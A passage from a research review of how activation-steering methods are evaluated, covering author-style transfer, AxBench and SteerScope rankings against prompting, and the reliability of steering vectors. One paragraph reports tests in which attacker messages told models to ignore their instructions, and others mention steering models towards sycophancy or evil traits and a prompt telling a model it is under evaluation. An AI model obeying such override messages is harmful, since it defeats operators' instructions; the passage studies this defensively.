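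|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, style vectors | 0.651 | 0.512 | 0.846 | 0.729 | 2.24 |
| Reddit, global steering | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.862 | 0.770 | 1.58 |
| Reddit, TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.735 | 4.40 |
| Reddit, A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.873 | 0.821 | 1.26 |
| Twitter, style vectors | 0.727 | 0.503 | 0.823 | 0.714 | 2.08 |
| Twitter, global steering | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.881 | 0.707 | 1.20 |
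| Twitter, TinyStyler | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.871 | 0.746 | 2.33 |
| Twitter, A3S | 0.742 | 0.756 | 0.896 | 0.748 | 1.16 |
| Long-form, style vectors | 0.665 | 0.648 | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.94 |
| Long-form, global steering | 0.658 | 0.701 | 0.877 | 0.836 | 0.97 |
| Long-form, TinyStyler | 0.628 | 0.714 | 0.875 | 0.703 | 0.32 |
| Long-form, A3S | 0.674 | 0.715 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 1.00 |

A3S beats both steering baselines on every style score and on SBERT, and its outputs stay close to the source texts in average length. But its LUAR lead over global steering is only 0.005 on Reddit and 0.002 on Twitter.

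The scores also make the imitation look closer than it is, because two embeddings at right angles already get a Towards score of 0.5. On the Reddit development texts, the unsteered Llama model's cosines convert to scores of about 0.57 for LUAR and 0.81 for StyleDistance. Without these unsteered scores, a reader could easily mistake a StyleDistance score of 0.87 for near-perfect imitation.

Part of A3S's advantage over global steering comes from the search for a steering strength. On the Reddit development texts, with both methods fixed at a strength of 0.5, Qwen's Style-CAV score was 0.704 with A3S and 0.692 with global steering. When both used the search, the scores were 0.756 and 0.712. The SBERT score was about 0.04 to 0.05 higher with A3S in both cases, so the clearer benefit of using several aspects may be that it helps preserve meaning.

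The results also depend on the model. With Llama, A3S scored 0.551 on SBERT for tweets, compared with 0.704 for global steering, although A3S had higher style scores.

### Length and the advantage of a familiar benchmark

TinyStyler's Reddit outputs averaged 4.4 times the length of their sources. This could raise its style scores, since a longer text gives the embedding model more evidence of style and has more room for slang, punctuation or typical phrases. A rewrite can also be longer because it adds claims that aren't in the source.

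A single output can also distort an average length ratio. If a model expands a ten-character comment to 100 characters and leaves nine others unchanged, the average is 1.9. Tran and colleagues therefore also report the share of outputs more than 10% longer than their source, which was 69% for TinyStyler on Reddit and 11% for A3S with Llama.

Prompting was the most extreme case. Given a simple instruction to imitate the Reddit sample, Llama largely copied it. The outputs averaged more than 23 times the length of the source and had the highest LUAR score on the dataset, 0.849. A fairer style score would compare texts of similar length, for example by cutting the longer text in each pair to the length of the shorter one before embedding both.

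TinyStyler's training also affects the comparison. In *TinyStyler*, Horvitz, Patel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 800 million parameters on about eight million Reddit comments. The model learned to reconstruct each comment from a paraphrase and the comment's own style embedding. To imitate a new author, it receives that author's style embedding instead.

TinyStyler's training comments came from the Million User Dataset, which also supplies the Reddit benchmark. Horvitz and colleagues kept the people who wrote their own test texts out of training, so this does not necessarily mean that TinyStyler had memorised the answers. But it had learned from millions of similar comments, an advantage A3S did not have. Matching TinyStyler on Reddit would therefore be stronger evidence for A3S than beating it on tweets or essays.

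TinyStyler has a separate advantage on Style-CAV because the embedding that specifies its target style is also the one Style-CAV uses to score its output. Horvitz and colleagues also used this embedding to select examples for further training. In their own evaluation, they avoided this circularity by scoring authorship with LUAR embeddings. TinyStyler's lead on Style-CAV for Reddit and Twitter is therefore weak evidence that it imitates authors better.

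TinyStyler was at a disadvantage on the long-form dataset because Horvitz and colleagues had removed every comment longer than 60 tokens from its training data. This probably explains why its long-form outputs were only about a third as long as the source texts. Tran and colleagues treat this dataset as a test of unfamiliar material, but it also tests TinyStyler on texts longer than those it was trained on.

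Horvitz and colleagues' style scores are easier to interpret than Tran and colleagues' because they have fixed end points. Copying the source text scores 0 both for moving away from the source style and for moving towards the target style, while copying the target author's text scores 1 on both. Either kind of copying gets a combined score of 0, because copying the source fails on style and copying the target fails on meaning. On one set of Reddit authors, TinyStyler scored 0.83 for moving away but only 0.13 for moving towards the target, so its rewrites lost most of the source author's style but took on little of the target author's.

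### What readers preferred

Because the automatic scores were hard to compare, Tran and colleagues asked people to choose between Qwen with A3S and TinyStyler. Three people judged each of 70 Reddit rewrites. They chose A3S in 114 of the 210 judgements and TinyStyler in 71, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, they chose A3S 61.6% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.3% to 69.7%.

This supports A3S on TinyStyler's own benchmark, but the researchers chose the shortest examples to save reading time. They included the outputs when measuring length, so they probably left out the cases where TinyStyler added the most text. The survey also asked which rewrite better preserved the meaning, but the paper reports only one set of preferences, so it is unclear whether readers preferred A3S on both questions.

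GPT-4.1 compared rewrites from A3S and TinyStyler on all three datasets. With ties included in the total, it chose A3S 66.7% of the time on Reddit, 79.5% on Twitter and 92.0% on the long-form texts. It was asked only which rewrite was more likely to be by the same author as the sample. A rewrite like the one about Rooney could therefore win, and the results don't measure how well either system preserves meaning. The 92.0% is also partly due to TinyStyler's shortened outputs.

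The two systems were roughly tied on the simpler task of making text more formal or informal, where GPT-4.1 chose A3S 50% of the time and TinyStyler 45%. This fits the researchers' view that A3S helps most when a style combines several features. But neither the people nor GPT-4.1 compared A3S with global steering, so the preference tests can't show that readers would notice the effect of splitting style into aspects.

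### Author style without a source text

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests generation instead. Qwen3-4B receives an outline of a research paper and has to write the abstract in the style of the paper's author. The outline fixes the content but contains little of the author's wording, so the task falls between rewriting and answering an open question.

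One study compared two ways to get a steering vector from three of an author's abstracts. In the manual method, the model writes a neutral abstract for each of the three papers from an outline, and the vector is the average activation on the author's abstracts minus the average on the neutral ones. Both sets describe the same papers, so most of the topic should cancel out. The other method trains a network to predict the vector from the author's three abstracts, so it doesn't need outlines or a search for the steering strength.

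To measure style, Popp and colleagues embedded each generated abstract, found the three closest abstracts in a database of real ones, and assigned it to the author who wrote at least two of them. If all three had different authors, they chose the author of the closest one. Style accuracy is the percentage of generated abstracts assigned to the intended author. To measure quality, they had another language model choose between each generated abstract and the author's real one. They tested 203 authors, with one abstract each.

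| Method | Style accuracy | Preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, outline only | 31.0% | 97.9% |
| Three examples in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% |
| Manual steering | 34.5% | 94.3% |
| Predicted steering | 35.0% | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuned model with examples | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| Author's real abstract | 53.2% | |

The unsteered model scored 31.0% without any information about the author's style, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The classifier recognises topics as well as style, and researchers tend to return to the same topics. Popp and colleagues therefore judge the scores within a range from 31.0% to 53.2%. Steering covered less than a fifth of that range, or seven or eight more correct attributions out of 203. On 328 authors who were not in the training data for the classifier or the networks, the unsteered model scored 22.9%, manual steering 26.2% and predicted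 steering 28.4%.

Another experiment confirmed how much style accuracy depends on topic. Accuracy fell to 0.3% when the fine-tuned model wrote about other authors' papers in the target author's style. Either the model couldn't carry the style to a new subject or the classifier couldn't recognise it there. Style accuracy is therefore useful for ranking methods that work from the same outlines, but a score of 35% doesn't mean about a third of the abstracts successfully imitated their authors.

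The preference scores are also hard to interpret. If a model imitated the authors perfectly, the judge would have no reason to favour either abstract, and the score would be about 50%. Popp and colleagues note that such judges tend to favour text written by language models, so some of the drop from 97.9% could come from more human-like writing. That explanation fits the fine-tuned model's 38.1% less well, because its abstracts often had visible repetitions.

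### Whether there is one direction for an author's style

Manual and predicted steering differed by only one correct attribution, but their vectors at layers 18 to 20 were almost at right angles, as two random vectors with 2,560 entries would be. The average cosine similarities at these layers were −0.03, −0.05 and −0.04. The manual vectors acted on only these three layers, while the predicted ones acted on all 36, but a predicted version confined to the same three layers still reached 34.0%.

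Popp and colleagues conclude that different vectors can steer a model towards the same author's style. A new method's vector may therefore work as well as an established one even if the two are completely different, so evaluators have to compare the outputs.

The result doesn't rule out a single underlying style direction, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose activations had two entries and the style of the output depended only on their sum. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding either one raises the sum by 1. Each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1), the direction in which the sum increases fastest. The manual and predicted vectors could likewise both overlap with a shared style direction.

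The two methods might also raise style accuracy for different reasons. The predicted vectors come from embeddings of whole abstracts, which may contain information about the author's usual topics. The manual vectors contrast a person's writing with the model's, so they may include general differences between human and generated abstracts. Since the classifier's database contains only human abstracts, a general shift towards human writing could improve its accuracy without imitating a particular author.

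A3S has a similar weakness, because all of its aspect vectors subtract model-written text from the same human sample. Tran and colleagues found that these vectors had a large component in common, which they interpret as the author's overall style. At a strength of 0.5, steering with this component alone raised the Style-CAV cosine from about −0.2 to 0.267, while the full merged vector raised it to 0.378, so the shared component produced most of the gain. The remaining parts did not work alone but improved the result when added to the shared component, which suggests that they carry some style information. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared component may partly reflect the model that wrote the contrasting texts.

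Steering with a different author's vector would help to settle whether the vectors capture individual style. If one researcher's vector raised another researcher's attribution score as much as that researcher's own vector did, it would be making the text more human in general. Popp and colleagues list the lack of such a control as a limitation of their study.

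## Comparing methods fairly

A steering vector from a different author is one baseline, and other baselines rule out other explanations. A method's rank can depend on which baselines researchers run, how much they tune each one and what steering strength they use.

### Which baselines to run

The unsteered model and a random vector are the minimum baselines, and not every published method clearly beats both. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, a benchmark that compares 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models. On the larger model, its shuffled-label control raised the combined score for target expression, relevance and fluency by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 2. ODESteer, which did well on TruthfulQA in Skifstad and colleagues' tests, raised it by 0.037.

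Prompting is the most important baseline in practice, because anyone who can edit a model's activations can nearly always edit its prompt too. But prompting baselines can range from a hurried sentence to a carefully written instruction. SteerScope includes two versions. The simple prompt is one fixed sentence that requires content related to the target concept, even if it doesn't suit the question. In the other version, a language model writes a separate prompt for each concept. On the larger Gemma, the simple prompt got more of the concept into the responses than the model-written prompts did, but the responses were much less relevant to the question. On the smaller Gemma, the simple prompt did worse in both respects.

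Fine-tuning on the same training examples shows how well a model can do without steering. The usual way to fine-tune with less compute is LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a single network that edits activations to match a written description, such as "Be helpful." For their test on ten AxBench concepts, they list the unsteered model and four other steering methods as baselines, but they leave out the obvious comparison of putting the same description in the prompt. The test can therefore rank UniSteer among steering methods, but it can't show whether UniSteer works better than prompting, which is the main practical question.

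### Tuning and steering strength

A method that works when well tuned can seem useless with less tuning. In AxBench, a vector trained to make the model predict text containing the concept scored 0.001 at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a similar vector and used 72 runs to search for good settings, including the layer, learning rate and length of training. Their vector scored 0.568. They also varied the steering strength during training, so the search may not explain the whole improvement.

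The researchers gave every combination of method and training objective the same number of runs, which is fairer than tuning only the new method. But some methods need a longer search than others, and the researchers acknowledge that LoRA and LoReFT might have done better with one.

Steering strength needs separate attention because it trades target expression against side effects. The invented results below show how two methods can swap places.

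| Steering strength | A: target expression | A: side effects | B: target expression | B: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

Suppose an evaluator compares methods A and B, each at its strongest setting with side effects of at most 0.05. That setting is a strength of 2 for both methods, and A has the higher target expression, at 0.8 to B's 0.6. Another evaluator compares them at an equal target expression of 1.2 and finds that B is better, because its side effects are 0.12 and A's are 0.20.

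The disagreement arises because the two methods' curves cross. If we join the points with straight lines, A has fewer side effects up to a target expression of just under 0.9, and B has fewer from there up to 1.2, B's maximum. A is better for mild steering and B for strong steering, so a single ranking would be misleading.

The ranking of real methods can also change with the coherence level at which they are compared. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, steered models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and had judge models rate the trait and the coherence of each response. For each method, they found strengths that gave a coherence just above and just below a chosen level, then interpolated between them. On Qwen-2.5-7B at a coherence of 80 out of 100, a difference-of-means vector had an average trait score of 74.8, and a vector trained to make the desired responses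 more likely had 69.5. At the prompted model's coherence, which was higher, the difference-of-means vector scored 34.8 and the trained vector scored 51.8.

Heyman and Vandeputte also note that, at a coherence of 80, one of their single-layer methods had higher trait scores than prompting on two models. But the prompted responses had a coherence above 80. At equal coherence, the method scored lower than prompting on both Qwen (60.9 vs. 71.6) and Llama-3.1-8B (74.7 vs. 95.7).

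### The AxBench ranking

AxBench covers many kinds of concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees." For each of two layers in each Gemma-2 model, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from lists of sparse-autoencoder dictionary entries. The methods learn each concept from 72 responses that contain it and 72 that don't.

The steered model then answers ten new instructions at a range of strengths. For each concept, the evaluator picks the strength that works best on five instructions and reports the score on the other five. This keeps the choice of strength separate from the final test. Each score is the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency, and the scores below are averages at layer 20.

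| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | No result |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one vector to both detect and produce the concept. The researchers conclude that steering is far behind prompting and fine-tuning, but they count LoReFT as fine-tuning even though it is also a form of activation steering. LoReFT almost matched prompting on the smaller model. It was far behind on the 9-billion-parameter model, where prompting improved much more than LoReFT did.

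Sparse autoencoders score low on AxBench partly because some of its concept descriptions are wrong. The descriptions are automatic interpretations of the autoencoders' dictionary entries. When a description is wrong, the judge scores the output for one concept while the entry's direction pushes the model towards another. The other methods avoid this problem because they learn from examples that match the description. Jørgensen and Hansen got better results with different entries and labels, which fits this explanation.

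The judge's ratings are good enough for large differences like these. Yang and colleagues describe a check in which five people each rated 30 steered responses. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves. That agreement is only moderate, so a lead of a few hundredths of a point deserves some caution.

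### Learned methods that overtook prompting

Later methods closed the gap on AxBench's own score. The next table gives layer 20 results for some of the best of these methods and repeats the prompt's scores for comparison.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoReFT trained with RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
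| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

RePS, by Wu, Yu and colleagues, trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one containing the concept and one ordinary. Training makes the response with the concept more likely than the ordinary one when steering is on, and less likely when the steering direction is removed from the activations. LoReFT trained this way beat prompting on the smaller model, but no version of RePS did so on larger ones. On a separate set of 100 concepts, the RePS vector scored 1.269 on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, compared with 1.547 for prompting.

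HyperSteer trains a second network that reads the instruction and a description of the target, then produces the intervention. It outscored prompting by only 0.011 and 0.016.

A-PSR had the clearest lead, and it learns from prompting itself. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same response through a model with and without a steering prompt, then subtracted the activations to isolate what the prompt had changed. The change was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore computes

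h′ = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × z

where z is the steering vector, and w and b are learned values that set how hard to push at each token. If w · h + b is 2, the method adds 2αz. If it is negative, the method adds nothing. The "A" in A-PSR means that this happens at all layers. Training adjusts z, w and b until the activations come as close as possible to those that the prompt would have produced.

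Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that PSR can outperform the prompting it imitates because it can learn from only the responses in which the steering succeeded, while a prompt sometimes fails. On AxBench, A-PSR beat prompting because it expressed the concepts more strongly, though its answers were noticeably less relevant on the smaller model. On the larger model, it led by 0.045 points.

### SteerScope and the composite of side effects

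AxBench can detect only those side effects that make a response less relevant or less fluent. SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures concept expression, one measures how well steering holds up in other languages, and two measure dependence on training data. The other eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency, as rated by a judge model
- general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), mathematics (MATH) and the ability to follow precise instructions (IFEval)
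- social bias, with separate scores for questions that do and don't give enough information to answer (BBQ)
- the choice between a true and a false answer on TruthfulQA
- the share of harmful requests that the model answers and the share of harmless ones that it refuses (JailbreakBench)

For a metric on which higher is better, with an unsteered score of x₀ and a steered score of x, the loss is

d = (x₀ − x) / s

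where s is the length of the metric's scale, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. If lower is better, the subtraction runs the other way. The composite is the average of the eleven losses:

composite = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

If steering lowers fluency from 1.8 to 1.5 and MMLU accuracy from 0.60 to 0.55, with no other change, the losses are 0.15 and 0.05 as fractions of their scales. The composite is then 0.20 / 11, or about 0.018. A composite of 0.12 is much more serious, because it means the eleven scores fell by an average of 12% of their scales.

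The composite score counts improvements as negative losses, so they can hide damage elsewhere. If a steering vector made a model refuse 20% more of both harmful and harmless requests, the two changes would cancel out in the composite. Siu and colleagues' entanglement score avoids this by squaring each change.

At its chosen strength, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller Gemma and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite losses of 0.11 and 0.12. Yang and colleagues' separate results for 50 concepts with English instructions allow a comparison with prompting. On the smaller model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.312 points and the prompt written by a language model raised it by 0.957, a margin of 0.355. On the larger model, the margin was 0.326. All gains and losses are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2.

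| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| Simple prompt | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 | 0.985 |
| A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |
| LoReFT | 1.225 | 0.389 | 0.130 | 0.917 |
| HyperSteer | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 | 0.913 |
| RePS | 1.387 | 0.663 | 0.142 | 0.879 |
| LoRA | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 | 0.690 |
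| Difference-of-means vector | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 | 0.346 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.199 | 0.303 | 0.232 | 0.079 |

A-PSR still leads on the combined score, which is AxBench's measure, but HyperSteer no longer has its lead of a hundredth of a point over prompting. The training examples and the way of choosing strengths both differ from the original test, so it is unclear which change was responsible, though such a small lead was unlikely to hold under many changes.

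The ranking changes when the other side effects are included. On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt also had a larger composite loss. For A-PSR on the larger model, the losses in the table are about 10% of the scale for relevance and 5% for fluency, both below the composite loss of 12%. The table and the composite use different sets of concepts, but the comparison suggests that most of the damage was in areas that AxBench doesn't test.

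A-PSR produces more of the concept than prompting but has greater drawbacks. Some users would accept that tradeoff, so prompting isn't better for every purpose. The finding does rule out a steering method that is better than prompting on both counts.

### How far the finding reaches

Weighting the eleven metrics equally makes social bias count twice as much as mathematics, for example, because BBQ supplies two scores. Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, on both models, no method at any strength beat the written prompt on concept expression and side effects together. When they favoured weights that concentrated on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. The result is therefore fairly reliable for someone concerned with broad damage, but less so for someone concerned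 with only one or two abilities.

They also chose each method's strength on the same data they used to score it. This favours steering methods with many strengths to choose from, since the prompts have only one setting. The advantage should be small, because each method uses one strength for all its concepts, and that strength was chosen using thousands of responses. It also can't explain why steering failed to beat prompting. The comparison of whole curves doesn't depend on the chosen strength.

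Using the same strength for every concept may also have hurt steering, because a strength that suits one vector may be too weak or too strong for another. AxBench avoids this by choosing a strength for each concept.

A second objection concerns the choice of layer. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. In AxBench, difference-of-means vectors scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20. The RePS vector scored 0.756 at layer 10, where prompting scored 0.698, but it scored lower than prompting at layer 20. These comparisons are rough because the two layers have different concept lists, but an earlier layer might have given some methods a better trade-off. A-PSR steers at every layer, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

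The choice of concepts is a bigger limitation for evaluating sentiment, truthfulness or style. SteerScope, like AxBench, takes its concepts from a list of sparse-autoencoder entries, so most of the test consists of getting a model to mention a topic unrelated to the question. Mentioning apple trees in an answer about tax returns is bound to make the answer less relevant, but using a cheerful tone need not. SteerScope uses TruthfulQA only to test whether steering towards a concept such as apple trees has the side effect of making a model choose more false statements. This provides little evidence about methods designed to make answers true.

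Results on the three tasks are mixed. Prompting beat steering on sentiment in SteerEval, and example questions and answers in the prompt beat ITI on TruthfulQA. But steering did slightly better than prompting with example abstracts in Popp and colleagues' test of author style. Both SteerScope models were trained to follow instructions, which makes prompting a strong competitor. The methods might rank differently on a model without that training.

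### Where steering still has an advantage

An operator can raise or lower the steering strength in small steps, which Yang and colleagues regard as a reason to keep using steering. An operator can also adjust a prompt, for example by writing "mention this briefly" or "make this the main subject." SteerScope tries 14 strengths for most steering methods but only one version of each prompt. To show that steering gives finer control, researchers would need to compare it with prompts that ask for different amounts of the concept.

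Steering can also express a concept more strongly than some prompts. On the smaller Gemma, A-PSR beat both prompts by a wide margin. On the larger Gemma, the simple prompt was slightly stronger than A-PSR but reduced relevance much more. Neither result shows how strongly the concept could be expressed with a prompt designed to maximize it.

Many users may do best by combining prompting and steering. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this combination on formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas or answering in the JSON data format. With a prompt alone, the four models followed between 62% and 86% of the instructions. Adding a single-layer version of PSR raised this to between 83% and 93%, and every model improved. Coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. Steering alone did worse than the prompt on three of the four models, so it helped mainly in cases where the prompt failed.

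Steering also has an advantage when users try to override an operator's instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS vectors in reverse to keep a concept out of the responses. A prompt that forbade the concept worked better under normal conditions. They then tested a separate set of 20 rule-like targets, adding messages that told the model to ignore its instructions. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the vector scored 0.734 out of 2, while the prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. Prompts became less reliable as the models grew larger. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Steering loses its advantage if the attacker can edit the activations, because they can then remove the vector.

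## Testing robustness

Most of the results so far come from test inputs that closely resemble the examples used to make the steering vector. In practice, a user may write a different system prompt, ask for a different kind of text or use another language. A robustness test changes one of these conditions and keeps the vector and its operating point fixed.

### Other inputs of the same kind

A steering vector can have opposite effects on two questions from the same dataset. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at how contrastive activation addition (CAA) affected single questions as well as averages. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about the personality and attitudes of AI assistants, and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 Chat. For each question they computed

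m = log(p / q)

where p and q are again the probabilities of the target letter and the other letter. They measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means that steering pushes the model away from the target on that question. On several datasets, this happened for nearly half of the questions.

An average can easily hide such reversals. Suppose steering changes m by the following amounts on ten questions:

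+2.4, +2.0, +1.8, +1.5, +1.2, +0.9, +0.6, −0.4, −0.8, −1.2

The average change in m is +0.8, the same as for a vector that raises m by 0.8 on every question, but here m fell on three questions out of ten. A drop in m doesn't always change the answer. If m falls from 2 to 1.2, the target letter's share of the two probabilities drops from 88% to 77%, and the model still chooses it. So it helps to report both the share of questions where m fell and the share whose answer changed for the worse.

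*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the one on summaries, tested CAA with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets. It found reversals on about a third of all test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. We would expect a vector unrelated to the behaviour to lower m about half the time, so on the worst datasets steering did not consistently raise or lower m.

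The sentiment results could contain reversals too. In Turner and colleagues' film review test, steering raised LLaMA-3's share of positive continuations from 41.7% to 66.9%. Steering could have produced this gain of about 25 points by turning 25% of the continuations positive and none negative, or by turning 35% positive and 10% negative. To find out, an evaluator would need several continuations of each opening with and without steering, because a single pair can differ by chance.

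Some of the reversals in multiple-choice tests come from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues made the target answer "A" as often as "B" in the training examples, so that the vector would not just encode a letter. Steering still worked better on some datasets when the target was "A" and on others when it was "B," and the same happened with "Yes" and "No." Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter doesn't solve this, because the bias is in how far steering moves the model. Reporting results separately for each letter would reveal this bias. On some datasets, though, most of the variation was unrelated to letters or to "Yes" and "No."

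### Predicting reversals from the training examples

CAA gets its steering vector by averaging the activation differences from its training pairs. Braun and colleagues found that when these differences point in similar directions, steering tends to have a larger effect and fewer reversals. An evaluator can therefore check the differences before steering and treat disagreement among them as a warning sign.

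The steering vector (3, 1) from the hand calculation at the start was the average of the differences (2, −1) and (4, 3), whose cosine similarities with it are 0.71 and 0.95. The differences (−1, 4) and (7, −2) also average to (3, 1), but their similarities are 0.08 and 0.83, so the first pair gives almost no support for that direction.

The other warning sign is overlap between the two groups of activations along the steering direction. Suppose the examples with the property average 1 along this direction and those without it average −1. The groups barely overlap if each has a standard deviation of 0.5, but many examples fall on the wrong side of 0 if it is 2. The datasets with less overlap were easier to steer and had fewer reversals.

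This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a property was not the best for steering it. They compared different directions for the same property, while Braun and colleagues compared different properties and always used the difference of means.

In his thesis, Braun concludes that CAA is unreliable because one fixed direction is too simple for behaviours that the model encodes nonlinearly. Tan and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as poor training examples or a dataset that mixes behaviours the model treats separately. Any of these could scatter the training differences, so researchers can't identify the cause from the warning signs.

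Changing the format of the training prompts did not help much. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which differed in whether the prompt included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. They tested all the resulting vectors on the same plain questions. Every format had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. The vectors for a given behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, so very different directions produced similar results, as with Popp and colleagues' author vectors.

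Both warning signs come from tests of one model on multiple-choice questions. They would be easy to check on the sentiment or style datasets, since the calculation needs only the activations already used to compute the steering vector.

### Other wording

Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors with an added instruction, in the system prompt or the user's message, that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. The behaviours that were easy to steer with plain prompts were mostly still easy to steer. Across datasets, the rank correlation between the steering effects with and without the instruction was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

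A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would still be 1 if the new wording cut every effect in half. The effects did shrink on average, particularly on Qwen. To measure how much of an effect carried over, the researchers divided the old vector's effect on the new prompts by the effect of a vector computed from the new prompts. If this ratio is low, the operator should compute a new vector.

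Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both wordings. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't normally do. However, the relationship was weak. The correlation between the change in behaviour and the share of the effect that carried over was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, turned this kind of test into a pass-or-fail benchmark. They choose one steering strength for each method and model on separate calibration questions, then use it throughout. This matches real use, since an operator can't search for a new strength every time someone rewords a prompt. The main score is the average probability of the target answer on multiple-choice questions. A method then has to pass three "gates":

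- **Control:** the score is at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's, accuracy rises by at least 0.05, and the effect varies little between questions.
- **Utility:** average accuracy on general tests of reading, knowledge and language falls by no more than 0.02.
- **Robustness:** under the most damaging change to the prompt, the method keeps at least 80% of its original score.

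The paper gives full gate results for one behaviour, refusal, with two methods on four models. The methods are CAA and a version of inference-time intervention (ITI) that adds a classifier's direction to the residual stream instead of shifting selected attention heads. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the control gate. CAA passed the utility gate on all four models, but ITI passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

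### Retaining a score and retaining a gain

The robustness gate uses the ratio

score retained = steered score with the new prompt / steered score with the original prompt

This ratio includes whatever the model would have scored without steering. A better measure of the steering effect is

gain retained = gain with the new prompt / gain with the original prompt

where each gain is the steered score minus the unsteered score on the same prompts.

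The hallucination results for Llama 2 7B Chat show how much the choice matters. CAA raised the score from 0.59 without steering to 0.78. The researchers then changed the prompts in four ways. One version told the model that it was taking part in an evaluation of steering vectors (the role prompt). Another told it to follow a rule, such as always siding with humans. They also relabelled the options from A and B to 1 and 2, and encoded the questions in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their tables don't give unsteered scores for the changed prompts, so the last column is based on the assumption that these stayed at 0.59.

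| Change to the prompt | Steered score | Score retained | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 0.67 | 86% | 42% |
| Added rule | 0.64 | 82% | 26% |
| New option labels | 0.72 | 92% | 68% |
| Base64 | 0.49 | 63% | −53% |

Under the role prompt, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.67. This is 86% of the original score, which would pass the gate. The gain from steering fell from 0.19 to 0.08, which is only 42% of the original gain. The first percentage is higher because it includes the 0.59 scored before steering.

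The true gain retained could be quite different if the role prompt also changed the unsteered model's score. If that score fell to 0.50, the gain would be 0.17, or 89% of the original gain, but if it rose to 0.67, steering would have had no effect. Apparent improvements are uncertain for the same reason. On refusal questions, the role prompt raised the steered score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 0.75 to 0.86, but the prompt alone may have made the model more likely to refuse.

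The original hallucination scores may also be wrong. For this model, the paper lists the same scores for a second behaviour, both without steering and with each of the four steering methods, so at least one set is probably a copying error. It is also unclear whether a higher score means more hallucination or less. The table is therefore more useful as an illustration of the two measures than as evidence about hallucination.

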